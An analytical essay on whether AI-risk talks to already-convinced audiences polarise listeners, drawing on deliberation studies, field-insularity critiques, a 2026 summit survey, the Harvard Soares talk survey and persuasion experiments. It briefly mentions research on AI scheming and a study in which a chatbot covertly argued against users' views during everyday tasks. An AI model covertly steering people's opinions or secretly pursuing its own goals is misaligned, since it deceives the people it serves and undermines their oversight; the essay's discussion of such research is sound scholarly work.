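When most of an audience raise their hands to say they are worried about AI risk, they see that they have company, but any doubters in the room also see that they are badly outnumbered. Critics of talks to people who already agree are concerned about those doubters. They argue that some of these talks are worse than no talk, because an audience that keeps hearing its own opinion becomes more confident in it than the evidence warrants, and outsiders who notice this trust the field less.

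### How like-minded groups become more extreme

Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after discussing a subject together. For example, neighbours who lean towards gun control will probably favour it more strongly after discussing it with each other.

A common explanation is that people who lean the same way mostly know arguments for their own side. Suppose six friends each know four reasons to expect a catastrophe from AI and two reasons not to. They all know the same two reasons for doubt and share one reason for worry, but each also knows three reasons for worry that the others have never heard. After a thorough discussion, everyone knows 19 reasons for worry and still only two for doubt, though nobody has lied or given in to pressure. Their mistake is to treat the 19 as a fair sample of the arguments that exist, when several may be the same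 argument in different words.

The other explanation is that people want the group to think well of them. After hearing three respected colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 40%, someone who privately puts it at 10% may say 20% to avoid seeming complacent. The next doubter then hears no estimate below 20%.

Veteran researchers have already heard most of each other's arguments, so they hear few new ones at another talk, though they still care what their colleagues think of them. Newcomers have far more one-sided material left to hear. They are also the listeners a talk is most likely to recruit, so talks may most distort the judgement of the people with the most to gain from them. Many people who run introductory groups are not experts, and they have little incentive to check how solid the arguments are because they want members to start contributing.

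*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which 63 people in Colorado discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, in groups with others from their own city. Afterwards, the liberals from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, were more liberal on all three subjects, and the conservatives from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, were more conservative. A later article by the same researchers, *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), adds that opinions within each camp became more alike and that people shifted even when they gave their views anonymously. They were therefore not just trying to look good to the group, although a wish to belong can change private beliefs too.

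Discussion moved the two cities in opposite directions on the same questions, so wherever a question has a right answer, at least one city ended up further from it. The other city's view may have become more accurate as it became more extreme.

A lecture is only loosely comparable to the Colorado discussions. One speaker picks all the arguments, so they may be even more one-sided than in a discussion, but listeners hear much less of what the rest of the audience thinks. Audiences that already agree also don't always become more convinced. The self-described experts at the Harvard book talk rated the risk lower afterwards. The conversations over drinks are closer to what happened in Colorado, and defenders of these talks value that part of the evening most.

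Some discussions have the opposite effect. The political scientist James Fishkin gives participants materials on each issue before they deliberate. Sunstein (2000), writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, said that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and attributed this to participants receiving claims of fact and value on each issue. Colorado Politics (2026) describes one case in which the share of Republicans who wanted to force undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40% after they learned that these immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. The Republicans were presumably also talking to people from other parties, so the materials may not explain the whole change. A speaker at a safety conference has little control over who attends, but can hand out the best arguments against the talk's claims.

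### The complaint that AI safety is insular

Many people in AI safety learn the arguments, make friends and find jobs through the same few organisations. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues call the AI safety community an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The researchers studied its web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

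The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* there, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk because of the group's discussions. The student builds language models at work and reads safety research on the community's forums in the evenings. Someone in this position who began to doubt the danger could lose friends and a career.

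In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed recalled people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. This suggests that belonging matters a great deal to them, but also that they could disagree and stay. Ahmed is an open critic who calls the urgency around AI safety "manufactured". Ahmed's paper sets out to describe the community, not to test whether joining it makes anyone's beliefs less accurate. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue, told Hendrix that its contributors reviewed one another's papers, so the critics were partly relying on like-minded reviewers too.

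People inside the field have made similar complaints. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 safety experts for the research nonprofit FAR AI and asked what mistakes the field had made (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024). Eight thought the field was too insular. Two of them wanted more contact with academia, and two disliked jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which they thought put newcomers off and sounded cultish. Four said that people in the field don't think enough for themselves. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many were deferring to others without realising it, and Alex Turner complained of hero worship.

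Not every interviewee discussed every subject, so more than eight may have thought the field was insular. But all 17 were at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk, so McLean did not hear from anyone who had left the field because they no longer believed it. Nobody from MIRI was available, though several interviewees criticised it. The interviews took place before the field's largest efforts to reach the public.

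Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025) argues that when funders and researchers live and work in the same handful of buildings, they may mistake groupthink for truth. One of its examples is the rush into mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts inside a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this rush "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods.

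Transformer also quotes researchers who compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes. They warned that a small, close-knit group of authors already worried about AI might read too much into ambiguous behaviour. An audience of worried people may do the same when a speaker presents an experiment on scheming, because few of them have a reason to propose a more ordinary explanation.

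Insularity also has advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. Researchers who know each other can share a result in an afternoon. The field also tolerates some criticism, since Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the largest donors to AI safety.

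Fast sharing is riskier when nobody checks the results. In a pilot study of ten papers, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations or remaining risks, which would be surprising if researchers were carried away by each other's confidence.

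Researchers in AI safety also rarely write papers with researchers in AI ethics, who concentrate on present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Ethics researchers worked within their own field almost as much as safety researchers did. However, about half of the authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields, so many knew something of the other side's concerns. People can also learn from someone they never write a paper with.

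### The dispute over the 2026 summit

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for leaders in the field, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Most of the 59 wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power.

One critic objected that the organisers had presented this poll result as agreement among the field's leaders. The organisers had invited people partly because they belonged to one cluster of opinion, and before polling them had asked them to read memos in which prominent members of that cluster promoted this danger as a priority. The critic guessed that the cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

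An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards one cluster and that some of the most popular memos had promoted the priority. But attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and some of the organisers' early choices won fewer votes than others. The organiser also said that many attendees had thought about these questions long before, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The organiser did not have full data on this. Comparing the answers people gave before reading the memos with those they gave afterwards could largely settle the point.

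Other people asked who was missing, and one listed five further camps, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented. A stricter test, also proposed in the discussion, is whether the organisers invited each camp's strongest critics of the consensus, because a guest from MIRI who agrees with the hosts adds little variety.

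Attendees disagreed about the size of the danger. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but the middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. If years of shared conferences had made them as alike as the Colorado result would suggest, their answers should have been closer together.

Some of the spread is probably there because attendees disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One attendee put the chance of extinction alone below 10%. A single survey also can't show whether the whole group has become more worried over the years while still disagreeing.

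The middle half of their forecasts for when AI will be able to do more than 90% of jobs fell between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of forecasts for full automation was much more spread out, from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The questions differed, and AI improved a great deal between the two surveys. Self-selection probably explains part of the gap, since people who expect such systems soon have more reason to work on safety.

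People in a field can also use a closed meeting to argue with each other. In their memos, attendees disagreed about whether current models are already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in stronger systems, and about whether handing alignment research to AI is a plan or only a hope. They might have spent the whole session defending the premise that AI is dangerous if the audience had doubted it. McLean also heard more dissent than expected. Seven interviewees at least partly accepted the standard story, in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.

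### How the field looks from outside

Talks to people who already agree might also damage the field's reputation. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to feel the suspicion you would feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". An audience applauding what it already believes is unlikely to reassure them. But Saphra also said safety research is now a very hot topic in universities, so that suspicion has largely faded even though the talks have continued.

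Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind, told McLean that the field had made outsiders mistrust it by raising large sums, seeking influence in companies and governments, and keeping information secret. This is a better argument against private summits than against public lectures, which are among the field's most open activities. Most of the public may not have an opinion of the field that talks could damage. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that the usual response is "Who are you guys?"

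In a comment published by Transformer, a reader of the insularity article argued that researchers who speak mainly to each other don't develop the language they need to reach anyone else. This objection applies more directly to talks. A speaker whose audiences always understand their shorthand may not find out that it needs explaining until they speak to an outsider, such as a government minister.

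The worst harm would be violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's head. According to Transformer, the man had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, an activist group that condemned the attack. One alleged attacker's use of a chat server is very weak evidence that talks lead to violence. Transformer also suggests that political organising gives angry people a better outlet, which is a reason to hold more meetings.

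### Talks that repeat the case and talks that test it

Repeating the case gives listeners more reasons for a conclusion they already hold. A speaker can also test it by explaining the best objection in words a critic would accept, describing a prediction that failed, or sharing the stage with someone who disagrees. Any of these could make listeners less sure. If a critic with five new reasons for doubt had joined the six friends, the friends would have gone home with seven reasons for doubt instead of two, alongside the same 19 reasons for worry. It is harder to stop people wanting to fit in, but a speaker can collect anonymous estimates before anyone in the room has given an opinion. Organisers who want to cheer up tired supporters may not welcome a critic, although Solnit's defence of preaching to the choir also called for critical thinking.

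Nobody has measured whether either kind of talk harms listeners' judgement. Higher risk estimates after a talk wouldn't prove harm, because a good talk can raise estimates for good reasons. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a talk that repeats the case for AI risk, a talk that tests it, or a waiting list. Some months later, they could ask everyone for an anonymous estimate of the risk, the strongest argument against their own view, and forecasts of AI developments over the next year. The talk that repeats the case would look harmful if its listeners had become more confident but forecast no better than the others, and had got worse at explaining the opposing argument. To measure the effect on outsiders, researchers could show them recordings of both talks and ask how much they trust each speaker.

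The study would have to be fairly large because the summit attendees' estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. With that much variation, the averages of two groups of 59 people would have to differ by about nine points before researchers could be reasonably confident that the difference was not due to chance.

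## What surveys at AI risk talks show about changes of belief

The best evidence on how an AI risk talk affects an audience that mostly agrees comes from the Harvard book talk of March 2026. Listeners answered the same short survey on their phones before and after Nate Soares spoke. Their average estimate of the risk rose by about six percentage points, and most of that rise came from people who had heard less about the subject beforehand.

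### One evening at Harvard

According to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, Soares began by imagining mad scientists who say they are breeding highly intelligent razor crabs and plan to let them control factories and weapons. He said people might laugh at first but should worry once the scientists start to show progress.

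The talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether today's language models might understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes or so. So listeners heard objections as well as the case for worry, though Soares could answer them.

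Kestin and Soares wrote up the results. Of about 180 people in the hall, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. The researchers could match 89 people across both. The main question was how likely AI is to cause extinction or a comparable loss of human power if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages.

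| Measure (89 people) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Agree that AI risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was. It is the middle person's answer, so it could only move by whole ranges, and the smallest possible rise was 20 points. The mean rose by 6.4 points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. If each of the 35 who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, 29 or more would have gone up in only about one in 17,000 talks. The rise was almost certainly not due to chance, but these figures don't show what caused it.

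### Familiarity and movement

In the second survey, Kestin and Soares also asked how much people had heard about the arguments before that day. The table shows numbers of people, calculated from the survey's percentages. The last column is each group's average change multiplied by its size, which shows how much the group contributed to the total.

| Had heard beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) | Net points |
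|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 | +180 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 | +310 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 | +96 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −40 |
| Total | 88 | 28 | 6 | | +546 |

The first two groups made up about half the respondents and supplied 490 of the 546 net points, or about 90%. This share is approximate because the group averages are rounded and the table leaves out one person who had heard nothing. That person must have gone up, since the study counted 29 rises and these four groups account for only 28. The overall means imply a total of about 570 points, which would put the first two groups' share at 86%.

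How high people had put the risk beforehand did not significantly predict whether their beliefs changed. This is the most important result for the dispute about talks to persuaded audiences, because it suggests that people who agree with the speaker can still have something to learn. The people whose beliefs stayed the same were mostly those who already knew the arguments. A speaker who wants to know whether a talk will change an audience's beliefs should therefore ask how much of the case its members have heard, as well as whether they agree with it.

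With only 89 people, the study could have missed a weak link between earlier estimates and movement. A correlation weaker than about 0.2 would not have been statistically significant. The correlation between familiarity and movement was stronger, at −0.38.

AI experts can also agree that AI is risky without knowing the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. It is one of the main reasons people give for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. Only a tenth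 of the people Field contacted replied, so AI experts in general may be more or less familiar with the idea than these respondents.

The Harvard results also support part of the case against these talks. Among the 42 people who had heard a great deal or called themselves experts, 32 gave the same answer twice. If the averages in the table held for other audiences, the average estimate would rise by less than two points at a safety workshop where 80% had heard a great deal and 20% were experts. It would rise by about ten points at a new student group where half had heard a little, 40% a moderate amount and 10% a great deal. Both audiences are hypothetical, and one evening's averages may not apply to other speakers, but the examples show how two audiences with the same opinions could respond very differently.

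The fall among experts is much weaker evidence. Only two of the ten changed their answers, each by about one range, and Kestin and Soares say the group is too small for firm conclusions. They suggest that experts may have found the question about language models more convincing than others did.

### Why the newcomers ended up higher

Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who knew little. If hearing the case raises an estimate by 12 points, those who heard it years ago should have started with much higher estimates. After the talk, people who had heard less beforehand tended to give higher estimates than people who had heard more.

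One possible reason is that the effect of a talk fades, and familiar listeners may once have had the same rise and lost it. Another is that people who keep reading eventually find good counterarguments and lower their estimates. In both cases, many of Harvard's newcomers would later lower their estimates too, and a speaker would be wrong to count their 12-point rise as a lasting gain.

The newcomers may also have been unusual, since people who know little about AI risk but choose to attend a talk on it are probably more worried than others who know as little. Field found that the least familiar experts were the least concerned, which is consistent with the Harvard talk's title having put off unworried newcomers. If so, the 12-point rise may not apply to newcomers who wouldn't have chosen to come.

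People also answered the familiarity question after the event, so they may have judged how much they already knew by how much the arguments surprised them. That could explain some of the link between familiarity and change of belief, even if the more and less familiar groups had read the same things. Asking the question on the first survey would have avoided this problem.

### When there is little room to rise

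The share who agreed that AI risk should be a global priority rose by only three points, from 93% to 96%, or from 83 to 85 of the 89 people. Only six people had not agreed before the talk, so the number could not have risen by more than six. This is a ceiling effect, in which a measured change looks small because people started near the top of the scale.

Strong agreement had more room to grow. It rose from 65 people to 76, a net gain of 11 when 24 had not already given the strongest answer. The survey could not have recorded an increase among the other 65, so it doesn't show whether they felt more strongly afterwards or the same.

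Other audiences would have had more room to move toward agreement. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. Only four of the 89 people at the talk were undergraduates.

Listeners who already knew the arguments barely changed their estimates of the risk. The average estimate before the talk was about 50%, and people who had heard a great deal did not start significantly higher than anyone else, so the lack of change wasn't because their estimates were already too high to rise. Something about knowing the arguments, or about the kind of people who know them, made them less likely to change their estimates.

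### Other explanations for the rise

Kestin and Soares did not use a control group, though some message tests on the general public and one study of a conference did. Without one, nobody can say how much answers would have changed if the same people had spent the hour thinking about AI by themselves, or had just answered the survey twice.

People may also have felt pressure to give a higher number after an hour with a speaker who hoped they would. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in the result. This makes a repeat of the study by someone with no stake in the outcome more valuable, though it is no reason to disbelieve the figures.

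Forty people answered only the first survey. Some may have left early, and others may have been too unimpressed to bother with the second. If none of the 40 changed their estimates, the average rise across all 129 people who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Confidence rose too, most of all among people who had already heard a little about AI risk. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they were genuinely updating their beliefs. Critics who worry about groups talking themselves into certainty could take it as a sign of that instead, since a newcomer who has spent an hour on one of the hardest questions about the future perhaps ought to leave less sure. The survey doesn't show which reading is right, because it didn't check whether people understood the arguments or could explain the best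 objection to them.

The survey also didn't ask what anyone planned to do, and Kestin and Soares report no follow-up. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction already has an overwhelming reason to act, so raising the figure to 70% may not change their behaviour. The talk could also have led several people to write to their representatives without changing their estimates.

An older experiment had a control group and a follow-up, both of which Harvard lacked, but its participants read essays instead of hearing a talk. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes asking roughly three thousand readers to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Only about 2% of the readers had never come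 across the subject of AI risk, and 60% considered themselves at least fairly well informed about it.

Average concern rose by 0.5 on a ten-point scale, and people who read about AI risk ended up significantly more concerned than people who read a placebo essay on an unrelated subject. Alexander surveyed only half the participants beforehand, in case people remembered their first answer and felt they should raise it. Being surveyed first made little difference. One reader objected that people who knew which kind of essay they had read might still have said they were worried out of politeness, and the placebo can't rule that out.

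A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. If Harvard's rise faded at the same rate, it would be down to about four points by mid-April.

Alexander also compared readers by familiarity. Those with only a little gained 0.8 points, against 0.5 for the whole sample. They were 38% of the participants, so the others must have gained only about 0.3. Alexander thought the two groups had moved about equally and suspected that the difference was noise. It may be, but it is in the same direction as Harvard's.

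### The Munk Debate

Most of an audience in Canada had also accepted the danger before anyone spoke. On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against. According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience supported the motion in the opening vote and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds.

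The final count was much less reliable. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote later by email, and nobody outside the organisation knows how many did. Von Wendt first saw figures of 61% to 39%. A commenter on the post later reported a corrected tally of 64% to 36%. That fits the official result in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), which was a three-point swing and a win for the opponents.

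A swing that small could easily be due to who happened to reply. Even if 1,000 people chosen at random from the audience had voted by email, the margin of error would have been about three points. Epstein writes in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that the app for the Soho Forum, another debating series, counts only people who vote both before and after a debate, and that he still regards any win by less than five points as a tie. The Soho Forum's count is more careful than Munk's, but their margins are not strictly comparable because Soho voters can also choose "undecided".

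Many people can also change their minds when the swing is small. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had done so, but the votes show only the net change. If 9% of each side had switched, the supporters would have lost about six points and gained three, and the result would still have been 64% to 36%. A majority has more people to lose, so the same rate of switching on both sides moves the vote towards an even split.

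A yes-or-no vote would also have missed much of the change in belief at Harvard, since someone whose estimate rises from 50% to 70% may think the threat is real both before and after. The Munk vote can't show whether the supporters left more worried, less worried or unchanged.

The two events also handled criticism differently. At Harvard, a moderator raised objections and the speaker answered them. At the Munk Debate, two well-known researchers argued the opposing case and had as much time as the other side. A speaker who wins over a friendly audience when a moderator asks the hard questions may do less well against a real opponent. This is only a guess, though, given one unreliable vote and several other differences between the evenings.

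One commenter on Von Wendt's post thought that LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but moved towards Bengio, mostly because they "only made points I already knew and agreed with". This is only one person's report, but it shows how someone who knows one side of a debate well may learn more from the other side.

### Other audiences, before and after

Before-and-after surveys of live talks about extinction from AI are scarce, and the nearest comparisons concern other worries about AI. VICE reported on an Intelligence Squared US debate, held in New York before the current wave of AI, on the motion "Don't Trust the Promises of Artificial Intelligence". At the start, 30% of the live audience supported it, 41% opposed it and 29% were undecided. By the end, support had risen to 59%, opposition had fallen to 30% and 11% were undecided.

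That is a far larger change than either AI risk event produced. Support rose by 29 points while the undecided share fell by only 18, so some opponents must have changed their minds too. But the debate was mostly about hype and jobs. A listener could support the motion because they expected AI to disappoint, which is almost the opposite of thinking it might become powerful enough to kill everyone. The result is evidence that an audience with many undecided people can shift a long way in one evening, but weaker evidence that AI risk speakers could cause such a shift.

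*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) reports on school workshops about how AI works and how to use it safely, with 163 usable survey responses afterwards. Students rated their knowledge of AI considerably higher after the workshop, but the only detectable change in their attitudes was a slight shift in how much they worried about AI's effect on jobs.

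If a survey had asked these students only about their attitudes, the workshops would have looked nearly useless. Harvard's survey has the same limitation, since the 54 people who didn't change their estimates may still have learned something they could later explain to a friend. However, the students' own ratings don't prove that they learned much. Their interest in technical careers rose only slightly, and the researchers doubt that a single day is enough to change what students go on to do.

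## How well persuading outsiders works

People who advise speakers to address outsiders instead of believers assume that outsiders will change their minds. The newcomers at Harvard did, but they had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI risk, which most outsiders will never do. The largest body of evidence on persuading people who didn't ask to hear an argument comes from election campaigns, and it is discouraging.

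### Election campaigns

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In most of these, researchers randomly chose which voters a real campaign would contact, then compared them with voters it didn't contact. Contact in the last two months before an American general election had an average effect of about zero. The paper's best estimate from the earlier experiments was that letters, calls and visits win over one voter in 800, and its most optimistic estimate was one in 175.

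Campaigns that contacted voters many months before an election often persuaded them at first. In one experiment, television advertising immediately gained a candidate about five points, but the gain had disappeared by a later survey. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing side spent heavily on finding voters who would object to them. Working America, the canvassing organisation behind the nine new experiments, tested its pitch early on a sample of voters and then focused on the kinds of people who had responded to it. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017).

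Contact worked better on ballot measures, where it moved about three voters in a hundred. Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain the difference. Most Republicans will vote for the Republican regardless of what they read in a Democratic leaflet, but a ballot question about sentencing has no party label.

AI risk is more like a ballot question than a presidential race, at least while neither American party has claimed the issue. If voters start evenly split, a three-point gain means about one opponent in fifteen changed sides. The simple model of persuasion and recruitment assumed one in five. Lowering that rate to one in fifteen reduces how much a recruit must be worth for the talk to believers to do more good, from ten changed minds to about three.

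In *Hear This*, the columnist George Monbiot (2026) attributes the zero effect to how campaigns talk to voters and thinks better methods would work. The same two political scientists had already found some support for that view in Miami.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep

Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested whether a conversation of about ten minutes could reduce prejudice against transgender people. They first recruited voters for what looked like an unrelated online survey, so that they could measure attitudes without mentioning the canvassing. Then 56 canvassers visited unannounced. The 501 people who came to the door had been randomly assigned to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling.

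The canvassers asked voters to explain their opinions and showed them a video with arguments from both sides. They asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and suggested that transgender people go through something similar. At the end, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

Warmth towards transgender people rose by about ten points on a survey scale called a feeling thermometer. Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect was still there three months later. Support for a local anti-discrimination law also rose, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, though this showed up only after the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question. An attack advertisement temporarily lowered support in both groups but did not close the gap between them.

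Fewer than 3% of the 68,378 voters the researchers invited answered the first survey, and people who agree to a series of surveys may be more willing than most to reconsider an opinion. The method also relied on memories of unfair judgement, which most people have, whereas nobody has a memory of losing control of a superintelligence to draw on.

Results this good are unusual. *Effective Strategies for Changing Public Opinion* (Harris, 2021), a review for the Sentience Institute, concluded that direct attempts to change attitudes tend to have "small" or "very small" short-term effects. One textbook in the review estimates that a third to two-thirds of an attitude change remains after four to six weeks, but some newer studies found that effects faded within days. Small studies may also overestimate effects. In a set of 418 experiments on reducing prejudice, the average effect was about half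 as large among the fifth with the most participants. Many of the studies Harris reviewed used short messages in artificial settings, and Harris thinks a book, a documentary or a long conversation may have a larger effect.

### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

More recent experiments measured how much skilled persuaders can change the opinion of a stranger who has agreed to listen. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people in Britain to discuss a policy by text message with a human or an AI system, without telling them which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much opinions changed compared with a non-political chat.

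| Persuader | Immediate change (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human ended up supporting it, depending on the kind of persuader, compared with 48% of those who talked to an AI. Changing the minds of one in five outsiders therefore looks quite achievable, at least on the day of the conversation.

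Persuading outsiders looks much less achievable when the effect is measured months later. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, and in most cases about ten. The average effect of the human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect of the AI systems fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. If debaters who had prepared for hours and stood to win cash prizes had no detectable effect months later, one talk is unlikely to have a lasting effect by itself. AI risk may be a somewhat easier case, because a newly worried person will keep coming across news about AI, whereas many participants probably had little reason to think about their policy again.

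*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that getting people into the conversation is a separate problem. The study recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a specific proposal by one percentage point, too little to tell apart from no change. Among others, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view moved support by 21 points.

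The researchers measured the 21-point effect immediately afterwards, on an issue about which few Americans have firm opinions. Even after they added features to steer people towards economic subjects, four in ten of the people meant to see the covert arguments never did. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, and about 60% of the effect on their attitudes to it remained after three weeks.

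Joshua Kalla worked on the near-zero campaign result, the Miami study and the chatbot experiment, and their findings are compatible. Many people will reconsider when they give an argument ten minutes of real attention, but campaigns mostly fail to get that attention. In general elections, even people who stop to talk at the door rarely change their vote.

### From conversations to lectures

None of these experiments tested a lecture. A lecturer can't ask 200 people about their own experiences or answer each person's private objection, so the results may not apply to lectures.

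There is some evidence that lecturers, who can tell a story but have little chance to listen, lose less persuasive power than one might expect. In *Listen for a change?* (2025), Broockman, Kalla and two colleagues had canvassers talk with 1,485 Americans by video about unauthorised immigration. They randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened to the participant's opinions in a skilled, non-judgemental way. The story changed attitudes for at least five weeks. Listening made people think better of the canvasser but did not make the story more persuasive.

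A lecturer may also have some of the AI systems' advantage over people who have to type, because speaking can convey a lot of information quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute that advantage largely to the number of factual claims the systems made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, it typically wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, while a coached debater wrote fewer than 300. At 150 words a minute, a speaker can say 1,900 words in about 13 minutes, which is as long as Soares spoke at Harvard. However, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones in these conversations, so persuading an audience of strangers doesn't show that the speaker's case is sound.

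Advertising a lecture makes it less persuasive. Harris notes that people resist a persuasive message more when they are warned about it, and a poster for a talk called *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* is such a warning. Print also seems to suit complicated material better than other media, so giving an outsider a book may work better than inviting them to hear its author.

The bigger difficulty is getting outsiders to attend, because speakers don't pay their audiences the way researchers pay study participants. The obvious remedy is to speak where outsiders have gathered for another reason, such as a university course, a staff meeting or a conference on a different subject.

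### Tests of messages about AI

Studies of AI messages are closer to the subject but have weaker designs. The most discouraging for AI risk speakers is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a message test by the Seismic Foundation and its partners. The researchers asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times over. Jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked existential risk fourth.

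Trippenbach and colleagues say this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They even suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with the message.

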